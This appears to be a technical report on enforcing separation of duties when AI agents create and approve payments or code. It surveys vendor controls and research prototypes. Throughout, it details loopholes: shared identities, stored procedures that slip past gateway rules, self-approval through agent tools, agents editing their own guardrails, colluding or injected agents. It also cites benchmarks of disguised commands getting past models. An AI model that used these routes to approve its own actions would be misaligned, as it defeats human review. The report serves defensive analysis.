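| Approvals of Alice's Copilot pull request | One required | Two required |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Blocked | Blocked |
| Alice and Copilot | Can merge | Blocked |
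| Copilot and Bob | Can merge | Can merge |

If only one approval is required, a change could reach the main version without any person but Alice reading it. Requiring two would bring in another person, provided Copilot is the only automated reviewer whose approval counts. GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts, could be another. GitHub (2022) added a setting to stop people from using Actions to bypass required approvals, but at the time it still allowed approvals from Actions by default. A firmer solution is to require approval from a team that contains only people, which GitHub's rules support for chosen files.

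Copilot's independence as a reviewer is also limited because it takes its custom instructions from the branch under review, so whoever opens a pull request can change the reviewer's instructions in it. GitHub designed it this way so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. Sandhu's argument that separation should extend to the people who write the programs applies here. An administrator could use the file limits to keep Copilot from approving changes to its own instructions.

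Agents from other vendors can also have the shared-account problem. According to a reply in *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's forum, GitHub stops one Cursor automation from approving another's pull requests because they share an identity, and would allow the approval if their identities differed.

### Who may approve a deployment

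Merged code may still need approval before it is deployed. GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, read in August 2026, describes an optional list of up to six people or teams, any one of whom can approve a deployment. A separate setting prevents self-review, so whoever started the deployment can't approve it. Administrators can bypass both by default, but a company can turn that off.

GitHub's self-review setting compares the approver with the person who started the deployment workflow, not with the author of the code. If Copilot wrote a change for Alice and Bob started the deployment, Alice could approve it. The documentation doesn't mention agents, so a customer would have to test whether GitHub treats Alice as the person who started a deployment when an agent started it for her.

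### GitLab's authors and committers

GitLab calls its version of a pull request a *merge request*. By default, a merge request's author can't approve it, but other people who added commits can, according to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*, read in May 2026. An administrator can exclude those committers too. Authors can get around the default by editing the approval rule on their own merge request, unless the company blocks such edits. Companies that run their own copy of GitLab or use a dedicated one can stop project maintainers from relaxing the restrictions on authors and committers, according to *Merge request approvals*.

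The restriction on committers has a weakness that predates agents. A *rebase* replays existing commits on top of newer code and can replace the committer's name with that of whoever ran the rebase. If Bob commits part of a change and Carol rebases it, Bob may become eligible to approve his own work.

For agents, GitLab combines a service account and a person in one token, which it calls a *composite identity*. When Alice starts an agent, its access is

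access(Alice) ∩ access(service account),

so neither can use the other to gain permissions. According to GitLab's *Composite identity*, read in November 2026, the merge request names Alice as its author even though the service account opens it. GitLab argues that prompting an AI system to write code is "equivalent to writing the code yourself". It cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and other compliance frameworks that typically forbid people from approving their own code for production.

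GitLab's instructions for its developers, *Composite Identity*, also from November, spell out the danger. If the merge request named the service account as author, Alice could approve it herself, because the check would compare two different names. The instructions treat commits with similar care. Git, the underlying version-control software, stores both an author and a committer for each commit, and GitLab assigns them as follows when an agent pushes code:

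| Field | Alice starts the agent | A schedule starts the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Commit author | Service account | Service account |
| Committer | Alice | Service account |

GitLab puts Alice in the committer field because the optional restriction on committers uses that field's email address. The commit still shows that an agent wrote the code.

The protection is weaker for scheduled runs (the right-hand column), which have no human user. If Alice set up the schedule, nothing in the commit links it to her, so she could probably approve the resulting merge request. GitLab does log when somebody creates or changes an automation, which would help an auditor work out her role afterwards.

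Commits made through GitLab's web interface or API can also lose the person's name. When GitLab signs such a commit, it may replace the committer with the identity of the GitLab installation. The approval check then uses the commit author's email, which for an agent's commit would normally be the service account's. So if Alice had an agent add code to Bob's merge request this way, the restriction on committers might not stop her from approving it.

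It is also unclear what happens when an agent tries to approve a merge request. According to GitLab's instructions for developers, code relying on the "current user" runs as Alice, but developers should attribute most written actions to the service account. The instructions settle authorship, but not whose name the approval check uses. If it uses Alice's, it should refuse A2. If it uses the service account's, A2 could pass because it would count as a different party from the author.

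In GitLab's public tracker, the proposal *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review* would let companies decide whether approvals by GitLab's AI reviewer, Duo, count. Another proposal there, *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits*, describes a customer that wants two human approvals for an agent's code and one for a person's. GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies*, however, announced that companies can exempt chosen service accounts from approval policies. The exemption is meant for routine automation, such as version updates, but an agent using an exempt account would also bypass the policies.

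### Change requests in ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software for managing IT work and other business processes. One type of record in it is the change request, which someone might file to get permission to update their company's payment server. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, a ServiceNow agent runs by default as a "dynamic user", meaning the logged-in person who invoked it. It can instead run as an "AI user", which Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes as a new type of user record.

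Administrators can also limit what an agent does for its user. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*, the agent receives only the user's roles that are on an approved list. A company could leave the approver role off that list, but this static separation of duties would stop the agent from approving anything.

ServiceNow's material on agents doesn't describe a rule against approving one's own change request. Customers have built such rules themselves. *Change Request Self Approval* (2015), a post on ServiceNow's forum, describes a script that marks an approval record "Not Valid" if the requester and approver are the same person. *Change Approval Policies* (2020), by someone who had written similar scripts, reports finding no place for one in ServiceNow's newer approval policies. *Preventing Assignees from Approving Their Own Changes* (2025) offers a rule that needs no script.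 These posts suggest that the customers' standard set-ups lacked the check, but they are weak evidence about what ServiceNow includes today.

A customer's rule should work well with the dynamic user. If Alice's agent files a change request as Alice, the record should name her as the requester, and the rule would refuse an approval by her or by another agent running as her. With an AI user, the record would name the agent instead, so the customer would need to store the name of the person who invoked it and compare that name too. SAP, Oracle, Workday and Salesforce also sell agents for their business applications, but ServiceNow's design doesn't show how those agents behave.

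Okta tries to stop people from approving their own access requests, but warns that the behaviour depends on how a company assigns reviewers. If the company assigns a group, Okta won't automatically assign the requester as reviewer, even when the requester is the group's only member.

### Results of the four tests

In all four tests, an agent asks for the approval or the release. Code hosts' clearest protection covers a different and probably more common case, in which an agent writes the code and its own user tries to approve it. GitHub and GitLab both document a mechanism against this. The grades below assume that the company requires approvals and has closed the optional loopholes, such as letting authors edit their own approval rules.

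| Product, identity and date of reading | Same session | Later session | Two agents of one person | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, person's account, August to September 2026 | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced |
| GitHub, Copilot's identity, August to September 2026 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Enforced if a person approves |
| GitLab, person's account, May to November 2026 | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced |
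| GitLab, composite identity, November 2026 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Enforced if a person approves |
| ServiceNow, dynamic user, undated pages | Buildable | Buildable | Buildable | Buildable |
| ServiceNow, AI user, undated pages | Buildable | Buildable | Buildable | Buildable |

Turning off Copilot's approvals in GitHub stops Copilot from approving any pull request, including its own. This is static separation of duties, which doesn't pass the test. Customers have to do less work to achieve ServiceNow's grades than a gateway's, because ServiceNow already stores the requester and they only have to add the comparison with the approver. For an AI user, they also need the extra field for the person.

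### Conflicts spread over two systems

Each application compares only the names in its own records. Suppose the company registers suppliers in a purchasing system and pays them through the payment system. Alice's agent registers a supplier that doesn't exist. Bob's agent, working through a queue of invoices, creates a payment to it, and Alice approves the payment. The payment system compares Bob with Alice and allows the approval. The purchasing system's records show that Alice's agent registered the supplier, but contain nothing about the payment. Identity governance software could prevent this by never granting Alice both permissions, but then she could not approve payments to any supplier.

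Connecting two systems helps only if the connection passes on the person's name. GitHub lets outside services, including ServiceNow, approve deployments automatically. A company could have a connector open a ServiceNow change request for each deployment and wait for somebody to approve it. If the connector uses its own account, ServiceNow would record the connector as the requester, and Alice could approve the deployment of code that her agent wrote. To prevent this, the connector would have to send the name of the person behind the code, and the company would need a reliable list matching each person's GitHub and ServiceNow accounts.

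## Vendors' claims of separation of duties set against their documentation

Vendors of products that control agents' access often promise separation of duties, but they use the phrase for several different arrangements, some of which would still let A1 approve P-17.

hoop.dev makes an open-source gateway between agents and the databases, servers and web services they use. According to hoop.dev's *Segregation of Duties Best Practices for Autonomous Agents*, the gateway blocks forbidden commands, "preventing the same agent from both creating and deleting a critical resource without oversight". In hoop.dev's *Segregation of Duties for Agentic AI*, the company writes that its product "enforces segregation of duties on every request that reaches the resource". In a post on self-hosted models, hoop.dev adds that the requester "cannot both approve and execute a privileged operation". Elsewhere hoop.dev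 promises that auditors can prove "each change was reviewed by an independent party".

Other vendors are less specific. The identity vendor LoginRadius, in *Separation of Duties for AI Agent Workflows Explained* (2026), presents its controls as a way to "implement separation of duties across AI agent workflows". The automation company UiPath says in *Governance and security for the agentic enterprise*, a post about its 2025.10 release, that its measures bring principles "like least privilege, separation of duties, and traceability" to autonomous software. Oracle advertises AI-based risk software for "detecting separation-of-duties violations before provisioning access".

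### What hoop.dev's rules can refer to

Suppose the company keeps its payments in a PostgreSQL database and puts hoop.dev in front of it. A1 creates P-17 with an `INSERT` statement and later tries to approve it with an `UPDATE` that changes its status.

hoop.dev's *Guardrail Rules Reference*, read in September 2026, lists eight types of rule for the Sidecar, hoop.dev's component for inspecting traffic. They can test:

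- the kind of operation;
- the table it touches;
- forbidden words;
- text patterns;
- personal data;
- a web request's path;
- a web response's status;
- a risk level that a language model assigns.

All eight deal with the current statement or the response to it. None has a field for who created a row. A rule against deletion would stop an agent from deleting a resource it had created, but only because the rule stops every agent on that connection from deleting anything.

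hoop.dev does offer a hook for something finer. The Sidecar can send each statement to Open Policy Agent, along with the principal and a session ID. The rule against self-approval already shown for that engine would work here with the company's own list of creators, provided the policy could find the payment number in the SQL text.

| Arrangement in hoop.dev | A1 approves P-17, which it created | A1 approves P-18 | B1 approves P-17 |
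|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against every `UPDATE` | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Human approval of every command | Held | Held | Held |
| External policy with a list of creators | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |

Only the external policy produces the results the company wants, and the company has to keep its own list of payment creators. A rule that depends on who created the payment is therefore *buildable* in hoop.dev.

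Stored procedures, which are programs kept inside the database, can get past a rule against `UPDATE`. If agents approve payments with a statement such as `CALL approve_payment('P-17')`, hoop.dev reports the operation as `unknown`, because the statement doesn't show what the procedure will do. According to hoop.dev, a statement that matches no rule goes through, so an administrator who wants to block updates made this way also needs a rule against unknown operations.

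### When an approval step brings in a second person

hoop.dev's documentation gives much better support to its claims about human approval. In the November 2026 instructions, hoop.dev describes rules that hold each command until somebody approves it. The administrator chooses which groups make requests, which groups may approve them and how many approvals each request needs. An agent that connects through hoop.dev's MCP server would go through these steps:

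1. A1 submits the `UPDATE` that approves P-17. The gateway holds it and returns a review ID.
2. A member of an approval group accepts or rejects the request.
3. If the answer is yes, A1 tells the gateway to proceed, and the gateway runs the statement that A1 originally submitted.

The last step is well designed because it stops A1 from using its approval for P-17 on another payment, which an agent could do under a loosely written temporal policy in AgentCore.

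The weak point is who can review a request. According to hoop.dev's *MCP Server*, read in July 2026, the agent acts as the signed-in user and can approve a review with the `reviews_update` tool. The page lists membership of the reviewer group as the requirement for using that tool, but doesn't mention that the reviewer must be someone other than the requester. If Alice is in the group and A1 is signed in as Alice, A1 may therefore be able to submit a command and approve it without anyone clicking anything. A customer can test this with one non-administrator account.

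According to hoop.dev's documentation, administrators "automatically approve their own requests", and this is expected behaviour. The troubleshooting advice suggests that keeping an administrator out of the approvers' group prevents automatic self-approval. Members of "force approval" groups can also bypass the other approval rules, a feature meant for emergencies.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a requester can't both approve and execute an operation. hoop.dev bases that claim on the approval step happening inside its gateway, where the requester can't avoid it. But running the step in a separate program doesn't ensure that someone other than the requester makes the decision.

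The condition that matters is short. Let c be the person behind the creation of P-17, r the person behind the request to approve it, and v the reviewer. If the product guarantees that

v ≠ r,

then r and v can't both be c, so at least one person other than the creator has taken part in the approval. If the product checks only that v belongs to the right group, Alice can be all three.

| Creator of P-17 | Whose agent asks to approve it | Reviewer | Somebody besides the creator involved? |
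|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice's | Alice | No |
| Alice | Alice's | Bob | Yes |
| Alice | Bob's | Alice | Yes |

As on the code hosts, comparing account names isn't enough to enforce separation of duties. *Segregation of Duties for Agentic AI* recommends putting the agent's service account in its own group, but Alice could still review A1's requests because her account name would differ from A1's.

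A company can get the guarantee from hoop.dev by putting everyone who directs a payment agent in the requesters' group and other people in the approvers' group, keeping administrators out of both, and leaving the force-approval list empty. hoop.dev then enforces prior approval, because the release of P-17 can't run until someone in the approvers' group agrees. This is much like Nash and Poland's Green and Yellow teams. hoop.dev can also require one approval from each of several groups, but its instructions don't specify what happens when one person belongs to two of them.

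Even a genuine second reviewer may not learn the most important fact, which is who created the payment. According to hoop.dev's *Access Requests and Approval Workflows*, the Slack request shows the requester's name, email address and group, the connection and the exact command. Bob would see that Alice wants to approve P-17, but not that she created it. He might reasonably assume that Alice had checked a colleague's payment and that his own approval was a formality.

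The gateway can also interfere with a check that already works. It connects to the database under its own service identity so that agents never hold the password, which means all the agents share one login. If the payment system identifies people by their database login, it will block Bob's agent as well as Alice's, as it would with any shared account. The company can avoid this by passing the person's name in another field.

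### How other products describe approval

Akeyless, which sells software for managing passwords and remote access, documents the missing condition. Akeyless' *SRA RBAC Model* covers users who may both request access to a resource and approve requests for it. Such a user "is never allowed to approve their own SRA access request", and another eligible approver has to do it. (SRA is the company's secure remote access product.)

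But Akeyless applies the condition to access. If Bob approves Alice's request to use the payment system, she could create and approve several payments before her access ends. hoop.dev is better suited to P-17 because it can hold each command separately, but Akeyless is clearer about who may approve, and a payment control needs both.

Ping Identity announced in September, in *New solution brings enterprise visibility, runtime control and accountability to Claude* (2026), that its customers can require human approval for sensitive activity by personal agents. Ping ties each agent's session to a user and a device. According to Ping Identity's *Identity for AI*, its delegation tokens also identify both the person and the agent. Checking the reviewer's independence would require both identities, but a buyer should ask whether Ping compares them with the reviewer's.

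AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, read in June 2026, recommends human review for tools that write to databases, send email or move money. A workflow service pauses the agent, sends an approval request and continues after a human responds. The advice doesn't require that human to be someone other than the person who started the agent, which leaves that check to the customer. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends logging reviewers' identities with each decision. An auditor could use that log to find self-approvals, but only after the payments had gone out. Microsoft's `min_approvals` setting also leaves open whether the person who started an agent can approve its actions.

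### Separate agents for separate stages

LoginRadius uses the phrase differently. Its post begins with the example of a payment that one employee initiates and another must approve. It then proposes dividing an automated process among four agents, one to retrieve data, one to analyse it, one to approve the proposed action and one to carry it out. A policy engine can replace the approving agent. Each agent has its own identity and permissions, and the identity system rejects any action outside the agent's role.

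If A1 could only create payments and A2 could only approve them, this design would stop A1 from approving P-17. It would also stop A1 from approving P-18, so it is static SoD. Alice could still have A2 approve the payment. LoginRadius advises that a token should limit an agent to its own role even when its user has wider authority, but that would not stop her, because A1 and A2 would both be acting within their roles.

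The post does include one check that depends on earlier actions. If a single agent attempts several restricted stages of a workflow, "monitoring systems should flag the violation". A flag helps an investigator, but it may come after the money has been sent. LoginRadius doesn't describe where its product would store a record of the earlier stages or how a customer would write the rule, so separation of duties across workflows remains *claimed*.

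UiPath's claim gets the same grade, because its sentence about governance measures mentions separation of duties but gives no rule that compares two steps. *Governance and trust* explains that a coding agent has no access of its own and works through a command-line program signed in as "exactly one UiPath identity". That identity doesn't have to be the user's own, so a check that compared identities would link Alice's two agents only if she signed both in under the same one. UiPath tells customers to confirm the details against the platform's current behaviour before relying on the page for compliance decisions.

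Oracle's risk software checks for conflicts before somebody receives access, as the identity governance products do, so its advertised check wouldn't depend on who created P-17. In a series about agents for its Fusion business applications, Oracle lists "SoD-aware architecture" as a design consideration for customers. It labels the series thought leadership and notes that the advice depends on a product's capabilities and licensing. Oracle's separation of duties for agents counts as *claimed*.

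CloudEagle, which sells software for tracking a company's applications, writes with unusual frankness in *Why Segregation of Duties Breaks When One AI Agent Can Approve* that its product "doesn't enforce segregation of duties at the agent level". Instead, the product maps the systems each agent can reach and flags agents connected to both sides of a sensitive boundary, such as a request system and its approval step. It would flag A1 if A1 had access to both payment entry and payment approval.

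When one agent creates and approves P-17, its ID appears at both steps, and an auditor can find that in the audit log with a simple search. Alice's two agents are harder to catch because they leave two IDs, as a proper approval does. The same CloudEagle post gets this backwards, claiming that a violation by people is easier to catch because it leaves two user IDs on one transaction, whereas an agent's leaves only one.

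Separation of duties is harder to enforce when a process crosses several vendors' systems. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* suggests that companies ask whether they check for conflicts along a whole chain of transactions or only for each identity within each system. A vendor that assigns roles to agents should be able to answer that question with a worked example.

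### Reading, writing and approving

In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends that companies separate duties by design and "use different roles (or different tools) for read versus write" when a workflow includes both gathering evidence and fixing a problem. It also recommends requiring an additional approval for high-impact actions, such as deletion, export and changes to privileges.

This is sound advice for an agent that investigates faults. If the agent can only read, a planted instruction in a log file can't make it delete a server. But it doesn't help with P-17, because creating a payment and approving it are both writes, so an agent with the "write" role could do both.

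Dividing the write tools more finely would help. Cloudflare's *WriteGuard* describes a system that sorts write tools by risk. The company uses the system internally and plans to offer it to customers in a private beta. Opening a merge request is a "contained write", while merging one is "critical". A company could likewise class `create_payment` as contained and `approve_payment` as critical, and block A1 from using critical tools. The division would still be static, but it would separate the two conflicting steps.

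### Who may change the rules

Separation of duties can also apply to the people who build and govern agents. *Control 2.8*, part of a community framework for financial firms that use Microsoft's agents, states that no single person should be able to "initiate, approve, and deploy agents to production without independent review". The February 2026 version cites US financial reporting rules as one reason.

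This control does not directly affect P-17. Even if Bob reviewed A1 before Alice deployed it, A1 could still create and approve the payment. But the control does protect whatever rule the company uses against self-approval, much as Sandhu wanted to stop one programmer from changing every step of a process.

hoop.dev's MCP server shows why that protection matters. Its tools include ones for changing guardrails, approval rules and user groups, and an agent signed in as an administrator can use them. If Alice were an administrator, A1 could remove the rule that held its own command. A company should therefore sign agents in under accounts without administrator rights, and have somebody other than the agents' users maintain the rules.

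| Vendor and date | What the phrase refers to | Rule that depends on who created P-17 |
|---|---|---|
| hoop.dev, July to November 2026 | Blocked commands and human approval | Buildable |
| LoginRadius, March 2026 | Separate agents with separate permissions | Claimed |
| UiPath, 2025.10 release and undated documentation | A principle behind several governance measures | Claimed |
| Oracle, undated pages | Conflict checks before access, and design advice | Claimed |

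### When a static split is enough

The four tests start with an agent that may both create and approve payments, which many companies could avoid having. Suppose Alice's team may run only agents that create payments, and Bob's team only agents that approve them. Alice can't use A2 to approve P-17, because none of her agents has permission to approve payments. As with access packages, this protection carries over between conversations and is easy to audit, and the company doesn't need a payment history.

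Separation of duties has to apply to people as well as agents, and somebody has to maintain it. Microsoft describes how a team might give an agent a broad "Reader" role and later add write access so that it can fix what it finds, without reconsidering the original design. It warns that roles that are reasonable individually can be dangerous in combination. It recommends regular access reviews, new approval when a workflow changes, and tools that analyse an agent's combined permissions.

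CloudEagle rejects static rules as a substitute for separation of duties. It argues that a rule written months ago can't authorize a transaction that nobody anticipated, and that a human must authorize each transaction. This is a fair objection to an agent that approves its own purchases because they fall below a spending limit. It is weaker against a split between two teams, because the split only determines who decides. Bob, or an agent he is responsible for, still has to judge whether P-17 is a genuine payment.

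Requiring a person to review every decision also has drawbacks. CloudEagle gives the example of an agent that makes 500 decisions a day about software licences, which would take a reviewer more than eight hours at one minute each. AWS warns that sending every action to a human "produces rubber-stamp approvals". CloudEagle would let an agent remove an inactive user's licence without approval if the user has no active projects and the licence costs less than $50 a month.

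The company in the payment example is short of staff, so it can't easily keep two teams apart. It could still use static rules for the most dangerous steps, such as barring payment agents from changing a supplier's bank details. It could then compare the creator with the approver only for payments.

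## Research surveys and controlled tests

Most of the evidence about these products comes from their vendors. A controlled test can show whether a rule holds when an agent tries to break it, and researchers have begun to run such tests. Three experiments from 2026 resemble the payment example, but all of them used prototypes, so none tested a rule about conflicting duties on a product that a company can buy.

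### Two surveys of agent authorization

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how software decides whether an agent may act. It reports that the large cloud platforms' access controls check whether an agent may call a function, but not whether the call is safe given what the agent has already read or written. If that were true of every product, none could stop A1 from approving payment P-17 on the grounds that A1 had created it.

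The finding is limited to the products in the September review, which covers Amazon Bedrock Agents, Google's Vertex AI Agent Builder and Azure's managed identities, with sources up to mid-2026. Surapani and colleagues worked from documentation and did not run the platforms. They also did not assess the temporal policies added in August to AgentCore, which is a separate service from Bedrock Agents. Because of those policies, the finding no longer holds for all of Amazon's agent products, but it agrees with the documentation for Google's access policies and for ordinary Cedar rules.

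Surapani and colleagues also rated Bedrock Agents against seven requirements. It does fairly well on tracing calls, because every call leads back to the role the agent runs under. But the trail doesn't identify the person the agent works for, so it couldn't connect A1 and A2 with Alice. This gap seems common. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, cited in the review, only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

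The seven requirements do not include separation of duties. The closest one limits what an agent may learn by combining individually permitted calls. None of the ten families of mechanism in the review fully meets it.

In November, Zhou and Zhang described several research systems that do use an agent's history, including SEAgent, VIGIL, Bounded Agents and a system by Palumbo and colleagues.

| System | History it uses | What a rule can test |
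|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | A graph of interactions between agents | Patterns in the graph |
| Palumbo and colleagues | A graph of events | Conditions in Datalog, a logic language |
| VIGIL | Observed tool calls | The order of events and the flow of values between them |
| Bounded Agents | A session's history, scope and budgets | Prohibited combinations of actions |

Datalog suits the payment example well. A single rule could cover both A1 and A2:

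```
refuse_approval(A, P) :-
    created(B, P), works_for(B, U), works_for(A, U).
```

The system does not let agent A approve payment P if agent B created P and both agents work for the same person. A and B can be the same agent, so the rule also blocks ordinary self-approval.

As with a gateway's log, the rule works only if the system records every relevant event. Zhou and Zhang add that Bounded Agents' guarantee assumes the system decides on one action at a time. Bounded Agents also keeps a separate history for each session, so it would have the same problem as AgentCore when A1 returns in a new session.

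Zhou and Zhang also raise the problem that an approval can become invalid before the agent acts on it. Suppose Bob approves P-17 at noon, discovers at one o'clock that the supplier doesn't exist, and withdraws his approval. A1's release of the money is already queued and runs at two. A rule that requires only a past approval still permits the release, because Bob did approve the payment. To prevent this, the history must also record the withdrawal, and the rule must require that the approval has not since been withdrawn.

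### A prototype that separates proposing from approving

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a prototype that splits command execution among four roles. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate allows or blocks it, an executor runs it only if the gate allows it, and an auditor reviews the log. Like a gateway, this design separates the agent from the checkpoint. It doesn't check whether a record's creator is also its approver, so the experiment tested mechanisms that a payment rule would need, but not the rule itself.

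The benchmark has 313 cases. They include 54 harmless tasks, 74 openly dangerous commands and 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous command, for instance by writing a file path in an unusual form. The rest attack the approval process or introduce deliberate faults. Jing ran eight versions of the system, four of which show the trade-off between security and usefulness:

| Configuration | Disguised attacks that got through | Harmless tasks refused |
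|---|---|---|
| No check | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that inspects the command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles, with a file check before execution | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox, which limits where a program may write, produced the last large improvement. It also caused all the refusals of harmless tasks. The gate had allowed those tasks, but the sandbox blocked them because it permitted a different set of folders than the gate did.

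For comparison, Jing tested three language models with only a prompt telling them to seek approval before any dangerous action. Claude Opus 5 carried out 29 of 30 harmless tasks but let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks. GPT-6 Astra let through all 59. The comparison with the prototype is rough because the samples differ.

These figures also count every request for approval as granted. Jing chose this rule because an agent working alone might approve its own request. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in about a third of its calls, so an independent person might have stopped some of the attacks and lowered the attack rates.

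The tests of approvals are more relevant to P-17. Jing's first version checked only the description of an approved action, so an agent could get approval for one file, then swap in another and run it. In a live test, two of seven such attacks deleted a decoy file. None ran after Jing tied each approval to the file's exact contents. A later version accepted the same approval more than once until Jing made approvals single-use. By the same logic, Bob's approval of P-17 should lapse if anyone changes the amount or the bank account, and should release the money only once.

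The log lost records when several processes wrote to it at the same time, which would undermine any history-based rule. The loss was 9.66% with two processes and 31.32% with eight. If the record of A1 creating P-17 were lost, a rule in NeverDid form would let A1 approve the payment. In Jing's tests, a file lock reduced the loss to zero but made each write take about 4.5 times as long.

Old records were also slow to find. In a log of 50,000 lines, finding the oldest record took 228 milliseconds even after Jing had improved the search, while finding the newest took less than a millisecond. To check who created a payment that had waited weeks for approval, the system would have to do a slow lookup unless it had stored the creator's name with the payment.

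Jing ran everything on one Windows computer and simulated the sandbox for the main results. A rerun of 94 attacks against the real sandbox produced 66 usable cases, of which 5 (7.6%) took effect, close to the simulated 7.7%. But none of those five was among the five the simulation had predicted, so the match in the totals is partly luck.

### When agents approve one another

Jing also raises a problem that the experiment doesn't test. He quotes Kovrr, which pointed out in an August 2026 article that people can't approve their own requests but agents can, "by routing through each other".

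If A1 asks A2 to approve P-17, a reliable link from both agents to Alice is enough to catch it. This is harder to catch when Bob's agent, B1, is the approver. Suppose A1 creates P-17 and tells B1 that the supplier is genuine and the payment is urgent, and B1 approves it without Bob ever looking at it. Even a rule that compares the people behind the agents permits this approval, because A1 works for Alice and B1 works for Bob.

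A dishonest employee has to find a willing accomplice, but A1 only needs B1 to accept its message as true. A single planted instruction could also take over both agents. Surapani and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues in which a malicious instruction spread by itself through a group of connected agents.

A second agent's value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each agent accepts 5% of fraudulent invoices. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.25% of them (0.05 × 0.05). If the same invoices fool both agents, the figure stays at 5%.

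A second agent can still be useful. Microsoft's guidance, which Jing cites, gives a financial services example in which one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. The validating agent is more likely to catch an error if it looks up the invoice and payment itself than if it relies on the first agent's summary. A company could also restrict contact between the two. Zhou and Zhang describe SAGA, a research system that separates permission to contact an agent from permission for each later request. For large payments, the company could require Bob himself to approve. Jing's study excludes collusion between agents, so the experiment doesn't measure how well any of these precautions work.

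### Redpanda's tool boundary

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested a checkpoint based on one that their employer, the data company Redpanda, uses in production. It sits between an agent and a business system and handles both the call and the reply:

1. A connector translates the call into terms that a policy can use, such as "update this issue".
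2. A gate permits the call, denies it or holds it for an outside decision.
3. If the gate permits the call, the checkpoint can narrow the request before the business system receives it.
4. The checkpoint removes forbidden records and fields from the reply before the agent reads it.

The gate's decision depends on

κ = (A, a, o, x, h),

where A is the agent, a the action, o the resource, x the arguments and h any trusted information from outside the call. The name of P-17's creator could be part of h.

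The owner of the data writes a policy that limits what any agent may do, and each agent has a second policy that can only tighten those limits. Millstone and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the two policies together never permit anything the owner's policy forbids. If the payments department put its rule against self-approval in the owner's policy, Alice couldn't weaken the rule by rewriting A1's policy.

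Redpanda's event-history rules deal with actions that are acceptable individually but not as a series. For example, a rule can add up earlier events over a period and, if the total passes a limit, deny the next call or hold it for a decision. Millstone and colleagues give no example of a rule that compares the parties behind two steps.

If the checkpoint removes a field from a reply, they guarantee that the field's value is absent from that reply. For a history rule, they guarantee only that the same call and history always lead to the same decision, whatever order the rules are listed in. This guarantee requires the history to be trustworthy, in the right order and fixed while the gate decides.

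The gate must also finish deciding and recording one event before it considers another that affects the same total. A company might apply this rule separately to each payment, so that a second request about P-17 would wait for the first while a request about P-18 went ahead. AgentCore instead applies its limit of one authorization request at a time to a whole session.

Millstone and colleagues say Redpanda's production system has history rules, but they did not release or test those rules. They consider AgentCore's documented support for history stronger than their released prototype's.

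The experiment used a simplified version of the checkpoint with imitations of ServiceNow and the project tracker Jira. The team ran 71 tasks three times in each of 17 combinations of model and configuration, for 3,621 trials. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. A trial counted as a security failure if protected data reached the agent or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through.

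| Outcome | No rules | Six rules in the prompt | Same prompt plus checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent did what the task asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did the permitted work safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Some groups of similar tasks were much larger than others. When Millstone and colleagues gave each group equal weight, the checkpoint reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points compared with the prompt alone (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

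The second row is the closest to A1's attempt to approve P-17. Rules in the prompt prevented about a third of the forbidden changes, and the checkpoint prevented all of them. The third row shows a real drawback, but doesn't show how large it would be in ordinary work, because the team chose tasks in which the policy usually had to intervene. Only five of the 71 tasks should have gone through unchanged.

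Millstone and colleagues also tried having a second language model review the agent's messages. On Claude Sonnet, security failures still occurred in 58.6% of trials, because the reviewer acted only after the tools had run.

The experiment did not test human approval from start to finish, because the prototype can hold a call but can't run it after someone approves it. In production, Redpanda ties each approval to the exact request and to the person who decided. That person must have the authority to approve, but Millstone and colleagues don't state that it must be someone other than the person behind the agent.

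### Sapien's policies for single tasks

In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested rules that depend on earlier calls. Sapien is a prototype by researchers at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. For each task, a language model writes a policy that describes the permitted sequences of calls. The model normally receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so text planted in an email or web page can't influence the policy. Sapien then checks each call against the policy and the results of earlier calls.

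Sapien's notation could express a rule for an agent that creates one payment and then approves another:

```
create_payment@made .
approve_payment(payment_id=PREDICATE(is_other))

def is_other(payment_id):
    return payment_id != made.result.payment_id
```

The first line stores the result of the creation as `made`, and the dot means "then". If the payment system returns P-17, the agent may approve P-18 but not P-17.

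While the agent works, Sapien keeps one or more pairs (q, ρ), where q is a position in the sequence and ρ holds the stored results. It permits a call if at least one pair allows it. It may need several pairs because the same call can fit the policy in more than one way. For example, an inbox search could be the first step of either of two subtasks, and only a later call shows which one the agent meant.

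This history lasts for a single task, so A1 could create P-17 in one task and approve it in the next. A more basic problem is that Sapien keeps the agent within the user's wishes, while separation of duties must restrain the user too. Tiffany and colleagues state that Sapien doesn't second-guess the user's request. If Alice asks A1 to create a payment and approve it, a policy that follows her request permits both steps. The company would have to add its own rule to every policy or enforce it elsewhere.

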